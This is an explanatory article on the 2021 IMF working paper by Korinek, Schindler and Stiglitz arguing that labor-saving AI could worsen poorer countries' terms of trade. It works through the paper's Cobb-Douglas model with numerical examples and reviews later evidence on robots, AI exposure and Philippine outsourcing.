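# Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz on AI and Inclusive Growth in Developing Countries (IMF Working Paper, 2021)

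## The paper, its authors and the economics it relies on

In June 2021 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, a 47-page working paper by Anton Korinek, Martin Schindler and Joseph Stiglitz. It is mainly about how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect countries that depend on exporting the products of cheap labor. The authors write that worry about automation is widespread in rich countries, but that poorer countries have more reason to worry. If machines reduce the world's need for unskilled workers, the prices of these countries' exports may fall so far that the countries are worse off overall, even as the world as a whole grows richer.

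The IMF's Institute for Capacity Development, which trains officials from member countries, issued the paper in a series that publishes research in progress to draw comments. The cover carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The paper (WP/21/166 in the series) is not IMF policy, so citing it for the claim that "the IMF warned" of impoverished exporters misattributes the warning.

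Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who switched from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015. He now leads research at the AI company Anthropic, as Cole reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). Schindler is an economist at the IMF and, according to the IMF's page *Martin Schindler*, a deputy division chief and mission chief in its African Department. Stiglitz, a professor at Columbia University, supervised Korinek's doctorate there and shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets in which some people know more than others.

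### Three overlapping texts

The argument exists in three versions with easily confused titles and dates. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote the earliest, *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, without Schindler. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a funder of economic research, issued it on 4 February 2021. The Centre for Economic Policy Research in London issued it two days later, and the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States also issued it, so the same paper has three series numbers. Of the three versions, only this companion paper contains the formal model.

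The IMF paper followed on 11 June. It is almost all prose and charts, and Korinek and colleagues refer readers to the companion paper for proofs. They start with labor instead of natural resources, which come first in the companion paper because the mathematics is simplest there. In the first footnote, they describe the IMF paper as an extended version of a book chapter, with some ideas from the companion paper added.

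That chapter is the third version. It has a shorter title, *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, and appears in *How to Achieve Inclusive Growth*, an open-access volume from Oxford University Press edited by Cerra, Eichengreen and colleagues (2021). Schindler was one of the four editors, and another, Valerie Cerra, authorized the IMF paper for distribution. The hardback came out on 23 December 2021, so some catalogues date it 2021, although the copyright line gives 2022. Schindler's IMF page lists the chapter under the working paper's title. A citation to the three authors with the date 2021 can therefore mean either text, unless it includes the working paper number.

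### Trade, prices and wages

Both papers use the same imaginary country, with many people and little land, to show what is at stake. It exports manufactured goods made with cheap labor and buys food with the proceeds. In the example here, the goods are shirts, the food is rice, and the numbers are invented.

A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than its trading partners do. If a country must give up ten shirts to grow a sack of rice, and its partners give up only two, it does better to sew shirts and buy rice. This holds even if its partners are also faster at sewing.

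The terms of trade are the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. If a country exports shirts at $5 each and imports rice at $20 a sack, four shirts buy one sack. If the price of a shirt drops to $4, a sack takes five shirts, and the country gets a fifth less rice for the same amount of sewing. It should still trade, because growing a sack at home would mean giving up ten shirts. The country keeps its comparative advantage in shirts, but that advantage is worth less, so Korinek and colleagues write of AI "devaluing" the sources of comparative advantage.

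A certain kind of new technology could push the price of shirts down. Progress lets an economy produce more from the same inputs, but that alone does not determine who gets the extra output. The IMF paper's terms for this come from the British economist John Hicks. Suppose better machines raise the value of what an economy produces from 100 to 150, while the number of workers stays the same.

- Progress is capital-biased if labor's share of income falls: wages go from 60 to 66, so workers earn more, but their share drops from 60 to 44 percent.
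- Progress is skill-biased if the share of unskilled labor falls: the machine technicians take a larger part of the total and the sewers a smaller one.
- Progress is labor-saving if wages themselves fall: the total wage bill goes from 60 to 54, and workers are poorer in a richer economy.

The argument about trade depends only on labor-saving progress, the last of these. Progress is labor-saving if employers want fewer workers at the wages they paid before the innovation, so wages have to fall. Labor-using progress makes employers want more workers at the old wage. The authors consider the Industrial Revolution labor-using on the whole, though they add that in its early decades many people in British cities lived worse than country people had before.

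The categories overlap in practice. From the 1970s to the 1990s, computers in American offices and factories took over routine tasks and made people in problem-solving jobs more productive. This skill bias may explain nearly two-thirds of the relative shift in demand toward college graduates, according to an estimate by the economist David Autor and two co-authors that the paper cites. Korinek and colleagues think the bias may have been strong enough to reduce the real incomes of less educated workers in routine jobs, which would make it labor-saving for that group.

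### Export-led growth

Export-led growth is a development path that begins with selling cheap, labor-intensive manufactured goods abroad. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz describe it as the one model that has proved enormously successful for developing countries over the past half-century, and say it worked in East Asia. Factories provided jobs and gave the state something to tax, and their exports earned the foreign exchange that a poor country needs to pay for imports. Firms and workers also learned to make goods to the standard foreign buyers wanted.

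Korinek and Stiglitz recount that half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its comparative advantage was in growing rice. The Koreans rejected the advice because they saw that no one had ever become rich by growing rice. They instead used industrial policy, which is government support for particular lines of production, to build a new advantage. Economists call this dynamic comparative advantage, in contrast to the static kind that a country already has. East Asian producers started with cheap unskilled labor and over time moved on to more complex and valuable goods. Few people had expected this. In *Asian Drama*, published at the end of the 1960s, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted that Asia would not develop. Korinek and Stiglitz mention the book as a reminder to economists to be careful with forecasts.

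Learning is especially important in this account because poor countries are short of knowledge as well as capital. Work in exporting factories helped them gain both. Services sold only locally are a weaker substitute. Workers can learn on the job there too, but Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz cite research by Margaret McMillan and Dani Rodrik finding that growth in such services has typically done little for a country's overall productivity.

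The authors give several reasons to fear that the path is closing. Manufacturing's share of employment is falling worldwide, and earlier machines had already made cheap labor less important. The jobs that rich-country firms can send abroad also tend to be ones that machines can do, since offshoring and automation both require tasks that can be specified in advance. Firms may therefore bring production home to highly automated plants (reshoring), and in 2021 the authors thought the Covid pandemic might be speeding this up. Knowledge may also become harder to acquire. Governments paid for much of the research behind older technologies and left the results open to all, whereas private companies hold much of the knowledge about AI, along with the data.

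This would reduce the income of countries that already export shirts. Countries that have not yet built shirt factories would lose the route by which South Korea and its neighbors grew rich, even if their present income did not change.

### The argument in five premises

The loss of income is the more unusual claim, because it runs against the presumption that better technology benefits everybody sooner or later. Korinek and colleagues do not number their steps, but the reasoning comes down to these:

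1. AI lowers the world's demand for labor, above all for unskilled labor.
2. Poorer countries' exports depend on that labor.
3. The terms of trade of those countries therefore fall.
4. What they gain from higher world output does not make up for the loss.
5. The countries that win do not compensate the countries that lose.

The conclusion is that some countries end up poorer in absolute terms.

The fourth premise is needed because progress also has an opposing effect. As the world gets richer, it buys more of most things, including shirts, which supports demand for the labor that produces them. A country loses only if the first effect outweighs the second, and the model in the companion paper shows when that happens.

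The fifth concerns borders. Within a country, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. The authors think this need not do much damage to incentives, because many of the winners did nothing to bring about their gains. For example, a skilled worker whose pay rises after someone else's invention has been lucky. No government can tax and redistribute in this way between countries. Transfers between countries are voluntary and small, and the authors call compensation on the necessary scale "politically very difficult".

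"Absolute" is a strong word, and the claim covers only some countries. The authors write that in many developing countries, average income may well rise while large groups fall behind. In others, average income may decline. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that China could be among the winners, since its economy has changed so much that its advantage is no longer cheap labor.

If a new technology makes shirts more cheaply, the wages of sewers in the shirt country fall with the price, perhaps below what a family needs to eat. Better harvests at home would help, but the authors doubt that they would be enough to feed a population that used to live on imported food. They call this a possible return to the world that the English economist Thomas Malthus described around 1800, in which hunger limits population, and they ask whether rich countries would ignore the hunger or raise their barriers to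 migrants.

Much the same reasoning applies to oil as to labor. If AI helps the world use less fuel, the climate benefits, but an oil exporter that buys its food abroad becomes a resource-poor country with all its old development problems. The IMF paper makes a separate argument about market power. A firm can copy software at almost no cost and serve the whole world from one place, so profits collect in the few countries where such firms are based. This would widen the gap between countries even if the demand for labor held up.

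### Scenarios, not forecasts

Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz treat these outcomes as possibilities and report wide disagreement about AI. The views they cite range from that of the economist Robert Gordon, who holds that indoor toilets and electricity did more for living standards than recent inventions have, to the idea, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, that machines could improve themselves until human affairs change beyond recognition. In a footnote, they explain that they concentrate on the more adverse scenarios to help governments prepare, and add, "should they not materialize, so much the better." They also list forces that could counteract the adverse scenarios, including the labor needed for a shift to clean energy and service jobs, such as care for the elderly, in which people may still want a human being.

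Korinek and Stiglitz made this choice based on where they think research is most valuable. They argue that an economy can absorb a change that redistributes two percent of income, and that such changes happen all the time. Large-scale replacement of workers would be harder to absorb, so even a 10 percent chance of significant labor-saving innovation would justify close attention. They add that they do not consider such innovation improbable. In the IMF paper, Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz are more guarded on this point and write only that "one may argue" as much.

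Korinek still works with scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path to 2030. In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

However, both 2021 papers predict, without any "may" or "could", that growth through labor-intensive manufactured exports alone "will no longer be available" as a strategy.

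## How AI could make a labor-exporting country poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz built a model that shows when a labor-exporting country loses more from falling demand for labor than it gains from a richer world. The model is small enough to work through by hand.

### The model

The world makes a single consumption good from capital, K, and labor, L. Capital includes the skills of trained workers as well as machines, so L is raw labor. World output is

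Y = K^α L^(1−α)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. In competitive markets, the owners of capital receive a share α of output and workers receive the remaining 1 − α. The exponents can also represent the shares of tasks done by capital and labor. If α is one third, capital does a third of the world's tasks and earns a third of the world's income.

In the model, the poorer country owns only labor. It turns each unit of labor into one unit of a labor-intensive good, such as shirts, exports everything it makes, and buys the consumption good with the proceeds. The price of its exports therefore equals the wage, (1−α)Y/L, which is also its terms of trade. The other countries own all the capital and some labor. Their raw labor earns the same wage, so the poorer country is poorer only because it has no capital.

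In the model, automation is a rise in α, with machines taking over some of the workers' tasks. Firms can keep the old method, so they automate only if doing so raises output. Output per unit of labor is k^α, where k = K/L is the world's capital intensity, and this rises with α only if k is greater than 1. The threshold is 1 because of the model's units for capital and labor. At k = 2, the world has twice as much capital per unit of labor as automation needs to break even.

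The wage is labor's share, 1 − α, multiplied by output per unit of labor, k^α. Automation lowers the share (the displacement effect) and raises output (the productivity effect). Suppose workers earn two thirds of world income and automation moves one percentage point of that income to capital. Workers lose 1.5 percent of their income, so output must grow by 1.5 percent to offset the loss. In the model, output grows by about ln k percent, which is 0.7 percent at k = 2.

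In general, the wage falls if ln k is less than 1/(1−α), or

k < e^(1/(1−α))

In Proposition 3, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that automation meeting this condition is labor-saving and reduces both the terms of trade and the total income of the labor-exporting country. With α at one third, automation that firms want to adopt lowers wages if k is between 1 and about 4.5. Above that range, labor is so scarce relative to capital that workers gain from an invention that reduces the need for them.

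### A worked example

Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 units of labor, so k is 2. The poorer country has 40 of the units of labor, and automation raises α from 1/3 to 0.4. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the formulas.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 126.0 | 132.0 |
| Wage, and terms of trade of the poorer country | 0.840 | 0.792 |
| Income of the poorer country | 33.6 | 31.7 |
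| Income of the rest of the world | 92.4 | 100.3 |

World output rises by about 4.7 percent and the wage falls by about 5.7 percent. Workers in the rest of the world take the same pay cut, but capital owners' income there rises from 42.0 to 52.8, and governments there can tax it. A transfer of about 2 units, less than a fifth of the capital owners' gain, would restore the poorer country's income, but that country has no way to collect it.

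If k is 6 instead of 2, the same automation raises the wage by about 1.4 percent, and the poorer country gains. So automation does not always hurt labor exporters in the model. Oddly, the inventions that hurt workers most in the model are the ones barely worth adopting, because when k is just above 1, output hardly grows but labor still loses its tasks. Korinek and colleagues cite a similar result from a different model, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which robots are most likely to lower wages if they raise productivity only modestly.

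### Which countries lose

Most countries own some capital, and automation raises the return on it. Proposition 4 gives the point at which this gain just offsets the loss on labor. After a small step of automation, a country is worse off if its own capital per unit of labor is below

k × [1 − (1−α) ln k] / [1 + α ln k]

At k = 2 and α = 1/3, this comes to about 0.87, or 44 percent of the world average. A country with half the average capital would gain slightly, although its unskilled workers would still lose. The cutoff depends heavily on k. If automation barely breaks even, it mostly redistributes income, and nearly every country with less capital than average loses. As k approaches 4.5, the cutoff falls to zero and no country loses.

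These cutoffs cannot sort real countries into winners and losers. Nobody can look up k in the statistics, because its units depend on where a particular technology breaks even. The Cobb-Douglas form is also restrictive because it fixes how easily firms can substitute capital for labor and makes one number, α, determine both how many tasks workers lose and how much output grows. A real invention could displace few workers and raise output a great deal, which would leave the country in the example better off.

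### What happens when capital accumulates

The worked example has so far assumed a fixed amount of capital. But automation raises the return on capital there by about a quarter, so investors would build more. More capital makes each worker more productive, which pushes wages back up.

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) turned this into a general objection to the claim that technology can make workers as a whole poorer. The simplest version of their argument assumes one good and one type of worker. Markets are competitive, doubling all inputs doubles output, and investors supply any amount of capital at a constant interest rate. Better technology raises output. Investors cannot keep the gain, because new investment continues until the return on capital falls back to its old level. Labor is the only input whose supply cannot grow, so the gain has to go to workers.

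In the worked example too, if the return on capital goes back to where it started, the capital stock grows from 200 to about 293 and the wage ends up about 10 percent above its original level. The poorer country's income, which had fallen from 33.6 to 31.7, rises to 36.9. Korinek and Stiglitz agree that, under these assumptions, labor necessarily gains in the long run, and they describe the results of their two-factor model as short-run effects.

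Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting. They do not model the transition or how long it lasts, and it could be hard for a country whose people live close to subsistence. Their result also assumes a constant interest rate. According to slides on the result in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, wages could fall if capital is not in perfectly elastic supply, but workers would then be suffering from too little investment rather than too much.

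Korinek and Stiglitz's main reply is that labor may not be the only input in limited supply. They add a third factor, N, such as land or natural resources, which earns a share γ of income:

Y = A K^α N^γ L^(1−α−γ)

Investors can build more machines, but not more land. As capital accumulates, land becomes relatively scarcer, and landowners may collect gains that would otherwise go to workers. Automation can lower wages even after capital has fully adjusted, if natural resources are scarce enough relative to labor (Proposition 5).

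Substituting the long-run capital stock into the scarcity condition shows that wages fall in the long run only if k is below e^(γ/(1−α−γ)). Firms automate only if k is above 1. With α at 0.35 and land earning a tenth of income, automation therefore lowers long-run wages only if k is between 1 and 1.2. In the short run, the range for the same economy is 1 to about 6.2. The calculation has the model's limitations, but it suggests that land could make the loss permanent only for technologies that barely pay for themselves. If land's share shrinks to zero, the range disappears and Caselli and Manning's result holds again.

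The reply is stronger if the scarce factor is skilled labor. Korinek and Stiglitz briefly mention that skilled workers may take all the gains "plus some more", leaving unskilled workers poorer. Suppose capital and skilled workers each earn 35 percent of income and unskilled workers earn 30 percent. If the number of skilled workers is fixed, the same formula gives a long-run range of 1 to about 3.2. But unlike the supply of land, the number of skilled workers can grow as people acquire skills. Caselli and Manning show that if workers can move freely between occupations, every type of worker gains. That assumption is reasonable for a young person choosing a career in a rich country, but much less so for a garment worker in a country with few good schools, who would need a visa to reach the better-paid jobs.

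Caselli and Manning's general result allows for the losses that worry Korinek and Stiglitz. The result is that, with many types of workers, the average wage rises as long as investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Particular groups, possibly even most workers, can still lose. If the losers all live in the same few countries, a higher world average does not help them. Caselli and Manning suggest taxing the winners to compensate the losers, but acknowledge that this may be politically difficult, "especially if the winners and losers are in different countries". They also recognize that the owners of a scarce input, such as a rare earth that robots need, could take the gains, though they consider this a different argument from the usual one about technology and jobs.

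The short-run loss is therefore much easier to derive than a permanent one. A permanent loss for a whole country is most plausible if the country keeps depending on unskilled labor while other countries have the skills and capital.

### Resource-saving progress

In the version of the model for countries that export natural resources, the world produces with skilled labor, L, and resources, N. Resources earn the share 1 − γ. An innovation that lets skilled labor replace resources raises γ. Firms adopt it if resources are scarce, meaning N/L is below 1.

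Under Proposition 1, the exporter loses in both its terms of trade and its total income unless N/L is below e^(−1/(1−γ)). Exporters of a resource with a small share of world income are unlikely to avoid this loss. If oil's share of income falls from 10 percent to 9 percent, oil exporters lose a tenth of their revenue, and world output is unlikely to grow enough to offset this. Under Proposition 2, a country that also has skilled workers loses if its resources per skilled worker exceed a cutoff above the world average.

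The two papers' examples of such progress include software that runs transport networks more efficiently and technology that lets people work from home. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and Korinek and colleagues concede that this may raise demand for energy, but in 2021 they thought demand for carbon-based energy would probably fall on balance. Exporters of rare earths and of the metals in batteries and microchips could gain. The usual advice to oil exporters is to diversify into manufacturing, but labor-saving progress threatens that sector, so a country could lose its oil income and have no factory jobs to replace it.

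### Winner-takes-all markets

Everything up to this point assumes competition, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that an economy dominated by AI would be competitive. AI is cheap to copy but expensive to develop, and a rival would have to spend the development cost again just to share the market. A firm with many users can also keep improving its algorithms with the data those users generate, so even a competitor that stole the algorithms might never catch up.

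Economists call the firms that win such markets superstars. Korinek and Stiglitz think "super monopolies" might be a better name, since much of the profit may come from market power rather than superior technology. AI research also tends to cluster, so the places that lead may become "superstar countries". Korinek and colleagues expect most developing and emerging economies to fall behind, with China a notable exception. They also doubt that poorer countries could earn much by selling data, because more varied data may add little value and future algorithms may need less data.

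Neither paper formally models superstar countries, and a country can fall behind without becoming poorer. If it pays a foreign monopolist for software, it still gets the software. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models how a small economy could lose income when its firms replace local work with AI agents from abroad. An accounting firm, for example, keeps its local clients but sends part of their fees to a foreign supplier. If wages have already fallen to the lowest level people will accept, some of the displaced workers stop working.

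The outcome then depends on who keeps the savings. Using Brazil's national accounts as a reference, Levy Yeyati calculates that further use of agents in local services reduces the country's real output, net of payments for the agents, if their supplier has more than about 15 percent of the bargaining power. For exporters the threshold is about 66 percent, because they can expand their sales and earn the foreign currency to pay for the agents. Consumers may still gain if the agents become cheap enough.

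AI's effect on wages depends heavily on what displaced workers do next. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing economy that imports cheaper automation. In the model, displaced workers move into informal work, outside registered firms. Demand for informal goods and services rises, their relative price goes up, and this protects the real wage. This would give some protection to a country with a large home market, but less to one that depends on clothing exports.

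### When machines can do all the work

The extreme case in both papers is labor-replacing progress, in which machines can do every task that people do, at an ever lower cost. The Cobb-Douglas model cannot represent this, because output in that model is zero without labor. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore also consider a version in which capital and labor are perfect substitutes. If a machine can do a worker's job for $2 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than that. As the machine gets cheaper, the wage falls, and it may eventually drop below what a person needs to survive.

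Caselli and Manning briefly consider the same case and reach almost the opposite conclusion. If machines can replace people completely and nothing else is scarce, wages fall to zero, but so do all prices, and the economy reaches "total abundance". They note that this could not happen instantly and that studying the transition would require a different model.

The disagreement depends on whether something else remains scarce. If food still requires land, it will not become free, and Korinek and Stiglitz find that the long-run gains from productivity then go to the owners of natural resources. A country with farmland or minerals would still have something to sell. The shirt exporter, with many people and little land, would still have to buy food, but no one would need the labor it sells to pay for it.

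## How the paper has been cited and what later studies found

Few economists seem to have built directly on the IMF paper. In January 2026, the economics index RePEc listed ten works that cite Korinek and colleagues. This is a minimum, since RePEc asks readers to report missing citations. The closest in subject is a 2022 chapter on digital technology and development by Lili Yan Ing, Gene Grossman and David Christian. Another work is about innovation and social welfare, and another is about technology and employment. The rest cover more distant subjects, including blockchain, Portuguese firms with innovation subsidies, and the transport spending of Chinese households on a minimum-income program. Most of them probably cite the paper for a general point about AI, not for its argument about trade.

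In April 2026, the index showed no citations for the INET version of the companion paper by Korinek and Stiglitz. That count means little because the paper was issued in three series. Economists who build models have reason to prefer the companion paper, since it contains a formal model. *Burning the Bridge*, a 2026 modelling paper by Levy Yeyati, cites both the companion paper and a simulation by IMF economists on how automation can worsen the international position of developing countries. The simulation first appeared nine months before the IMF paper.

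### A second model in which poorer countries lose

That simulation is by Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* They thank Korinek for comments, but their model is different. Incomes in its rich region are 15 times those in its poor region, about the gap between the United States and low-income countries. Firms use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", which here include AI. Wages are higher in the rich region, so firms there already use more robots and gain more when robots become twice as productive.

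The size of the gap depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms replace workers with robots when robots become relatively cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, both regions gain equally. At 3, output per person in the rich region rises by about 39 percent in the long run and the poor region falls further behind. For some years the poor region's output shrinks because its savers invest in the rich region, where robots bring higher returns. The interest they later receive lets the poor region consume more than it produces. A country with few savings to lend would miss that benefit.

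When Alonso and colleagues add a second good and a second type of worker to their model, the poor region can permanently lose output. Skilled workers make up 30 percent of the labor force in the rich region and 2 percent in the poor one, and robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor region specializes in the good that needs more unskilled labor. The price of that good falls, and the region's output falls with it if robots replace workers easily enough. Caselli and Manning's objection is weakest against this kind of loss because the supply of skilled workers does not grow.

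The simulation supports the claim that falling terms of trade can outweigh the gains from progress, but only under its own assumptions. The evidence for a high elasticity is rough. Across 43 countries in 2010, manufacturing wages that were 1 percent higher were associated with about 1.65 percent more robots per worker, and the authors suggest a range of 1.5 to 3. They note in a footnote that if machines replaced skilled workers instead, the poor region's terms of trade would improve.

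### What robots did to exporters

Industrial robots have competed with factory workers since the 1990s, so their effects on trade can be measured. In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) compared local labor markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. Some had specialized in exporting goods whose production US factories later automated. US firms might have bought robots because of events in Mexico, so Faber used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the part of US adoption that those events did not cause.

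In a Mexican labor market with average exposure to US robots, the share of people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have without the robots. Nationally, this comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs. Machine operators with little education lost the most, and exports and the number of exporting plants also fell. Firms could have caused these losses by opening fewer new plants in Mexico or by closing existing ones and bringing the work home.

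A second study of US robots and Mexico reached a similar result for exports but a different one for jobs. Using data from 2004 to 2014, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, found that one more robot per thousand US workers, about twice the actual increase, lowered the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. They found no effect on wage employment. Faber points to differences in method, including that the second study used a measure of each place's specialization taken after robots had already spread.

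Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018) found the most favorable results for poorer countries in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, a study of trade between 26 rich countries and 181 others. When an industry in a rich country used 10 percent more robots, its imports from poorer countries rose by 6.1 percent, mostly because it bought more parts and components. Its exports to them rose by 11.8 percent, so its net imports fell. In the study's simulations, wages and welfare in poorer countries may rise, since these countries sell more parts and buy cheaper goods. However, Faber notes that Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers no longer find an increase in imports when they look only at the United States.

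Much of the disagreement may depend on whether an exporter competes with factories that use robots or supplies them. *North-South Trade* (2023) uses data on individual firms in poorer countries. Their exports fall when foreign robots enter their own industry, but rise when the robots affect them through the supply chain. For example, a car assembly plant can lose orders to an automated plant abroad, which may then buy more seat belts from a supplier in a poorer country. Clothing exporters sell finished goods, so they would be more like the car assembly plant. But few robots made clothes in the years studied, and Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers treat textiles as an industry without robots in their simulation.

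The Mexican studies support the link between automation in rich countries and weaker demand for exports made with cheap labor. They provide less evidence on the terms of trade, because their main results are about jobs and trade flows, not prices. If a country imports cars and machinery, its terms of trade can even improve when robots make those goods cheaper.

### Which workers AI affects

Korinek and colleagues expected routine, unskilled work to be most threatened, and in 2021 they saw AI as influential in only a few sectors, such as advertising. That picture is out of date because generative AI writes text and computer code, which puts it in competition with office workers. Georgieva (2026), the head of the IMF, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that investment in AI will probably exceed what the world spent on building the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet.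 She estimates that roughly 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, and about 60 percent in advanced economies.

A job is exposed to AI if AI could do or help with some of its tasks. Researchers usually score the tasks in each occupation, using experts or a language model, and then count the people in that occupation. The score does not show whether an employer will adopt AI, whether the worker will lose the job or get more done, or whether a cheaper service will attract more customers. Georgieva reports no apparent effect on the overall job market so far, although employers in Asia and the Pacific want about 10 percent fewer workers in highly exposed occupations.

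The World Bank estimates in its *World Development Report 2026* that 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries, as Roy reports in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*. The shares of jobs in which AI could raise productivity are much closer, at more than 18 percent in high-income countries and more than 16 percent in low- and middle-income countries. In the poorer countries, the jobs AI could improve outnumber those it could automate by more than three to one.

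Many workers will not get these gains without better infrastructure. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites estimates by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that people without adequate digital access hold about 17 million of the Latin American jobs that could benefit.

These figures weaken the premise that AI mainly reduces demand for unskilled labor. If office work becomes cheap while sewing still requires people, shirts become more expensive relative to office services, and a country that exports shirts gains. Alonso and colleagues describe this reversal in a footnote. The gain would last only until machines could sew too.

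Low average exposure can also hide a risk to exports, because a small share of a country's jobs can bring in a large share of its foreign earnings. The figures cover jobs in the country where the worker lives, but a client in Chicago might buy software instead of using a call center in Manila. The paper's point that firms can often automate the work they send abroad applies to these services as well as to factories.

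### Call centers in the Philippines

The Philippines is a good place to look for such losses. Its exports of digitally delivered services rose from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, according to a World Bank case study described in the Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). The World Bank calls the country a "mature lower-skilled exporter". IMF researchers found that outsourcing, particularly call centers, had the highest share of Philippine jobs at risk of displacement, according to the newspaper column *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*. The most exposed workers were women in well-paid service jobs.

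The industry was still growing in 2025, when it added about 80,000 jobs and ended the year with roughly 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in exports, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*. An industry association quoted by Manila Bulletin (2026) expected call centers and related services to increase revenue by about 5 percent and employment by about 3 percent in 2026.

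Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that mass displacement of office workers should show up first in the Philippines and India. But Fortune reports that between 2021 and July 2026, unemployment fell from 9 to about 5 percent in the Philippines and from around 7 to 6 percent in India. This is weak evidence about outsourcing because the period starts during the pandemic and national unemployment also depends on many other industries.

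In July 2026, the industry's main association cut its targets for 2028, citing AI and foreign competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). The last column below shows revenue per worker.

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40 billion | 1.9 million | about $21,100 |
| 2028, low scenario | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | about $23,400 |
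| 2028, high scenario | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | about $23,600 |

In the low scenario, the industry earns more in 2028 than in 2025 with about 50,000 fewer workers. Revenue per worker rises by 11 or 12 percent in both scenarios, so they differ in how much work foreign clients buy. If AI makes each worker more productive and clients respond by buying more, employment can keep growing.

Headcounts may also miss some of the damage. Nearshore Americas, a trade publication, reports union complaints about workers placed on "floating status", meaning they have no current assignment. The alleged cases include about 400 people at Wipro in Cebu and at least 1,500 at TTEC. Even if these figures are accurate, they are small next to a headcount of 1.9 million. So far, the Philippine export industry has kept growing despite the threat to it, and the evidence does not show the fall in demand for labor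 that the argument requires.

### Cheaper AI as an import

A country that imports AI benefits when the price of AI falls. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* simulates a 1 percent drop in that price for a typical Latin American economy, where half of workers have informal jobs. In the model, formal-sector firms combine imported AI with labor to make tradable goods. The results depend on how easily AI replaces formal workers.

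With an elasticity of 1.5, formal employment shrinks very slightly and informal employment grows. With 0.8, AI and workers complement each other, so both kinds of employment grow. Wages rise in both cases, but the cumulative gain is nearly four times as large with 0.8. In the baseline, formal employment starts to fall only when the elasticity passes about 1.35, rather than 1, because cheaper AI also leads firms to invest in other capital and expand. No one has directly estimated this elasticity for AI in Latin America. Formal employment would fall in Alonso and colleagues' range of 1.5 to 3, but they based that range on industrial robots.

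The trade balance improves and foreign debt falls at both elasticities, because the formal sector's extra output more than pays for the AI. This weakens any general claim that dependence on foreign AI must drain money from a poorer country. But if firms switch to AI because managers prefer automation, while its price stays the same, formal employment drops sharply and the country borrows more.

The model holds export prices fixed while the price of imported AI falls, so the terms of trade improve by assumption. It therefore does not test the main risk raised in the IMF paper, a fall in export prices.

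### Paying for foreign agents

Levy Yeyati does consider lower export prices, along with the cost of AI agents that firms rent from abroad. The country has to pay for these agents with export earnings, and the model gives a formula for how much the output of tradable goods and services must grow to keep national income from falling.

With the Brazilian figures, the formula gives required growth of about 12 percent if foreign agents take over a quarter of the tasks in local services, and about 31 percent if they also take over a quarter of the tasks in the tradable sector. For Mexico, it gives about 10 and 16 percent. In some simulations, consumption rises while income falls, because cheaper agents lower the price of local services.

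Once wages have reached the lowest level people will accept, falling export prices make the problem worse because firms respond by cutting hours. In the Brazilian case, before any use of agents, each 1 percent fall in the export price reduces national income by about 2.4 percent and consumption by about 1.3 percent. Korinek and Stiglitz's model leaves out this loss because it lets wages fall until everyone has work. Levy Yeyati's model strengthens the premise that world growth may not make up for worse terms of trade, but it assumes the fall in export prices and does not show that AI would cause it.

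The wage floor also causes much of the loss from agents. If wages could keep falling until everyone had work, agents that cut costs would raise the country's real output. The shares of income and spending come from national accounts for 2014, before generative AI. Levy Yeyati varies the number of tasks that agents take over because no one has measured it for either country.

Levy Yeyati adds that the longer AI agents do a job, the more expensive it becomes to go back to people, so the foreign supplier can charge more when the contract comes up for renewal. Bookkeepers, for example, keep their skills by keeping books, and firms train new ones on the job. No single firm has a reason to prevent the loss of these skills, because its own choice hardly affects the country's pool of bookkeepers. A rival supplier would limit the price increase if customers could switch to it cheaply.

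## The policy proposals and what became of them

Korinek and colleagues treat all of these losses as avoidable. They want governments to change what they tax and what they spend money on, influence which technologies firms develop and adopt, and rewrite international rules on tax, competition, patents and data.

### Taxing and spending at home

Most governments tax wages more heavily than other income, so labor-saving progress shrinks their revenue just when more people need help. In the worked example from the companion paper's model, automation raises the rest of the world's income by more than 8 percent. If wages there are taxed at 30 percent and capital income at 5 percent (both rates are invented), tax revenue still falls by about 2 percent. Georgieva similarly warned in October 2026 that AI could tilt the economy away from labor and toward capital, according to The Irish Times' *‘A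 slow-moving tsunami’* (2026).

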